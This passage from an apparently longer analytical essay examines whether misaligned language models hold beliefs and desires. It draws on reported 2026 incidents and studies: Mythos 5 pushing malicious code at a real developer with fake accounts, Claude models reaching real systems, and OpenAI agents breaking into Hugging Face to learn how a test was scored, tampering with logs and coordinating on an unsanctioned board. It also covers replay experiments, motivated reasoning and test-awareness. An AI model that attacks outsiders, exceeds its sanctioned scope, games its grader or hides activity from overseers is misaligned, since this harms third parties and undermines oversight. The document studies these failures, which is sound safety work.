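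Other findings suggest that misaligned models are doing more than playing a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared models trained to play a character with emergently misaligned ones. It looked for the direction in each model's activations that best separates true statements from false ones. On a scale where 1 means no change, the direction scored 0.97 after training in the role-playing models and 0.58 in the misaligned ones. The misaligned models also defended false statements more often when challenged. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. When misaligned models filled in questionnaires as various characters, they gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent between attempts.

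An actor who plays a murderer also has desires of his own, such as a desire for good reviews, which explain why he takes the part and why he stops when the play ends. It isn't clear that a language model has anything corresponding to the actor. Dubiński and colleagues speak of "conditional personas," which different cues bring out, and they don't suggest that anything behind the personas chooses among them. If nothing does, then on the dispositional theory, a model that played a role consistently enough, with flexible means and in enough situations, would have the role's desires. The models in these experiments seem to fall well short of that. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) says that they acquire "character-level behavioral dispositions," which seems about right, since a person can be callous or reckless without wanting anyone to get hurt.

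We can't tell from the training setting alone which of these explanations is right. Learning from sabotage could have given a model a malicious desire, a saboteur's role or a general tendency toward harmful answers, and in each case we would expect learning from a lesson to have less effect. We have to look at how the behavior varies after training.

### A copy without the training

A model that acquired the weights in Turner's adapter by chance would behave just as the fine-tuned one does. Researchers can already produce similar behavior without the harmful training. Vetter and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as high as 62% by adding a single pattern, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same kind of effect.

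So harmful training is only one way to produce the behavior. On the dispositional theory, how a model got its dispositions doesn't affect what it wants.

Training history still matters because no one can currently identify a disposition by inspecting a model's weights. The model that learned from poisonous fish recipes passed the ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues thought of asking it about a fishing trip because they knew what was in its training examples. A model that got the same weights by chance would give the same dangerous answers about the trip, but without that training history, researchers wouldn't have known to ask about it.

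## AI agents that attacked real systems: motives tested by replaying the scenario

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In one run it submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise, and it created fake accounts to press the developer to accept the code. The developer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. That run was the worst of the nine, out of 43, in which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that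 the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that it wanted to complete the exercise and believed the developer was part of it. A less innocent explanation is that it had the same goal and cared little whether anyone got hurt. In August, UK AISI said it could not yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real. But the two explanations predict different behavior. If the model attacked only because of a mistaken belief, correcting the belief should stop the attacks.

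### Replaying the attack

During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced words such as "personas," which wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the developer was not an authorized target, and that an attack would have consequences for real people.

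The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the outside world, so the replay put nobody at risk. The researchers ran the replay 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. They counted the model as continuing the attack if it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked it about the developer instead of letting it continue.

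With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking as often as before. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section that said the developer was real and outside the exercise, and told the model in capital letters not to attack. The model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. We can't tell why it continued less often. It may obey orders more readily than it responds to facts about harm. Or it may have overlooked the clarifications, which were scattered through a long summary, and noticed the new section because it was prominent. Testing an equally prominent section that stated the facts without forbidding anything would help distinguish between these explanations.

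Replays are evidence about dispositions because they show what the same model does when the circumstances differ in a chosen way. These replays are strong evidence against the simplest form of the innocent explanation. They don't show that the model knowingly chose to hurt someone, since it may not have believed what it was told.

### Saying one thing and doing another

On Robert Stalnaker's account, a belief that the developer was real should have affected what Mythos 5 did, depending on what it wanted. The model was disposed to say that the attack would harm a real person, but it didn't act differently. Perhaps it believed what it said and wanted to complete the exercise more than it wanted to avoid harm. Or perhaps it had a standing belief that didn't influence its actions while it worked, like a driver who says in a survey that texting at the wheel kills people but still texts while driving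 home.

The text the models wrote as they worked gives some support to the second possibility. Among the models that continued the attack, the share of attacking runs that contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%. This is evidence only about the occurrent states that a model puts into words. In many runs, the question of harm may never have come up. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its behavior in long, difficult tasks.

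The researchers compared seven models. Six often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the answers clearly conflicted with behavior in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### A belief that suits the task

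Mythos 5 often insisted that the developer was simulated, but its arguments were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such files. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year.

Every invalid argument that Mythos 5 was found to make supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. As the attack went on, it made more of these arguments and became more likely to say that the developer was simulated. But when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs, it judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs and toward a link in only one.

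The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task. If they are right, the model came to say that the developer was simulated because saying so allowed it to go on attacking. The innocent explanation, that it attacked because it believed the developer was simulated, would then be wrong. In Donald Davidson's terms, the reasons Mythos 5 gave may not have been the reasons why it attacked.

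A rival explanation involves no motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to call any doubtful environment simulated. We could test this by asking Mythos 5 about a similar developer when nothing in its task depends on the answer.

### The same test in other incidents

Anthropic's remark comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, which describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the task.

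In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies took 79% of it as a sign that the system was real, while the original model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt would have made even an unbiased reader slower to conclude that the system was real.

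Replays again showed a gap between what the model said and what it did. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the environment was real. The share of replies saying that the environment might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

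Timing may partly explain why a plain statement worked here when 16 clarifications had failed in UK AISI's replays. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. In UK AISI's replays, the model could take many turns after reading the summary. So Mythos 5 may have kept attacking partly because it was already doing so, much as someone on a day off may drive to work out of habit.

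But momentum can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 kept finding new ways around the obstacles to publishing the software. We would expect this flexibility from a desire, and a habit of repeating the last step wouldn't produce it.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 gives the clearest support to an explanation in terms of belief and desire. The model attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of its fictional target. When asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. If it attacked because it wanted to complete the exercise and thought it had permission, more evidence that the company was real should make no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission should. This is roughly what happened:

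| What Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

This explanation could have failed, so it isn't empty. But Opus 4.7 may instead just tend to stop when told to, without acting on any belief about permission. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that it had none.

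A third model attacked other systems after the machine it was supposed to target shut down. Anthropic replayed this case but told the model it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, which would be surprising if it strongly wanted the secret data. A model that keeps going because it isn't allowed to stop doesn't necessarily care about reaching the goal. An early version of Opus 4.6 also tried to end its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. These models may have wanted to comply with their instructions more than they wanted to succeed, though we can't assume the same of Mythos 5.

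### Inside the model and back to its training

Anthropic also looked for evidence in the models' activations, which are part of the basis of whatever desires and beliefs they have, using a tool that turns activations into English descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. Perhaps the model represented the truth while writing something false. But the tool's descriptions are sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own. Even an accurate description wouldn't show that the state it describes affected the attack. Showing that would take a steering experiment.

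The evidence about training is more direct. Anthropic had prepared some impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the version without. Later it took a copy from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such exercises. A model then scored three versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The average was about 5.2 for the midway copy before the extra exercises, 2.8 after them, and 4.1 for the released model.

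So training of this kind is probably a structuring cause of how a model reasons when it can't complete a task. We still don't know where the bias came from. Mild forms of it fell from 3.4% of training episodes to 2.0% during Mythos 5's training, so the training didn't obviously encourage it. We also can't tell from the scores whether the impossible exercises weakened a desire to complete tasks or taught the model a habit of stopping.

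### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The same month, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a test of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said they did so to steal solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, investigated and concluded instead that the agents wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

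Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. This makes the second motive more plausible than theft, because agents that can already cheat on every task have little use for stolen solutions but good reason to find out what the scoring program will accept.

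This explanation relies on what the agents did and what they wrote at the time. The writing is evidence about occurrent states, but it isn't fully reliable, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were fakes. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same motive, since some may have joined in only because others on the board were doing it.

Researchers could also replay this scenario with a full description of the scoring program given to the agents at the start. Agents that broke in to learn how the program worked would no longer have a reason to, while agents that wanted the solutions or were following others would probably still take part.

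Anthropic built a simplified simulation of this attack and tested eight of its released models in it. None of them attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce a disposition to attack, but OpenAI's agents may have acquired that disposition differently.

### When a model suspects a test

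To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 invented scenarios. In each, a model was stuck on a hacking exercise and could try to get further by attacking someone outside it. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
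|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score but may have quite different dispositions. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, the difficulty may have masked its disposition to attack, and it might attack if the task were easier.

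The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't be confident that better training explains it.

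Suspecting a test changes the stimulus, so a model that behaves well when it suspects one may not do so otherwise, just as drivers who slow down for a speed camera may drive differently on other roads. Its good behavior also doesn't show why the suspicion matters. The model may want to pass the test, or the suspicion may remind it to think about harm. To find out, we could tell it that the exercise is a test of conduct but that nobody will see the results of this run. If it only wants to pass, it should then be more willing to attack.

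A model could instead behave worse if it suspects that the people and systems around it are simulated, because it may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so its attacks are weaker evidence that it would harm a real person, though they still broke the rules of the exercise.

In any replay, the model may doubt what it is told. When researchers told Mythos 5 that the developer was real, they were describing the original incident correctly, but the replay had no real developer to harm. A perceptive model could reasonably have disbelieved them. Disbelief probably doesn't explain most of Mythos 5's attacks, since the model considered whether the results of its actions were simulated in only 9% of the replays that the researchers checked for this. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis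 of the replays because it was so often suspicious of the scenario.

Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 did in both incidents. OpenAI found such suspicions in 0.76% of its staff's real use of a model. Saying so is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a model's bad behavior.

### Do these explanations need efficacious desires?

Suppose that Mythos 5 attacked the developer because it wanted to complete the exercise. As with the tests for a wish for approval, we can't determine from the replays whether this desire produced the attack or only programmed for it, in Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's sense. But to predict when a model will attack, or to choose training that makes attacks less likely, people need an explanation that holds in new situations, whether or not the desire itself produced the attack.

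To accuse the model of motivated reasoning is to claim that a desire distorted its conclusions about the developer. It would be enough for the basis of the desire, rather than the desire itself, to have caused the distortion. But the same thing in the model must have both kept the attack going and distorted its reasoning. On the rival view, training gave Mythos 5 two unrelated tendencies, one to persist with tasks and one to call its surroundings simulated.

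Researchers could test this if they found a pattern of activations that seemed to drive the model to complete its task. Weakening the pattern should make the model less persistent on either view. It should also make the model better at recognizing that the developer is real, but only if the charge is correct.
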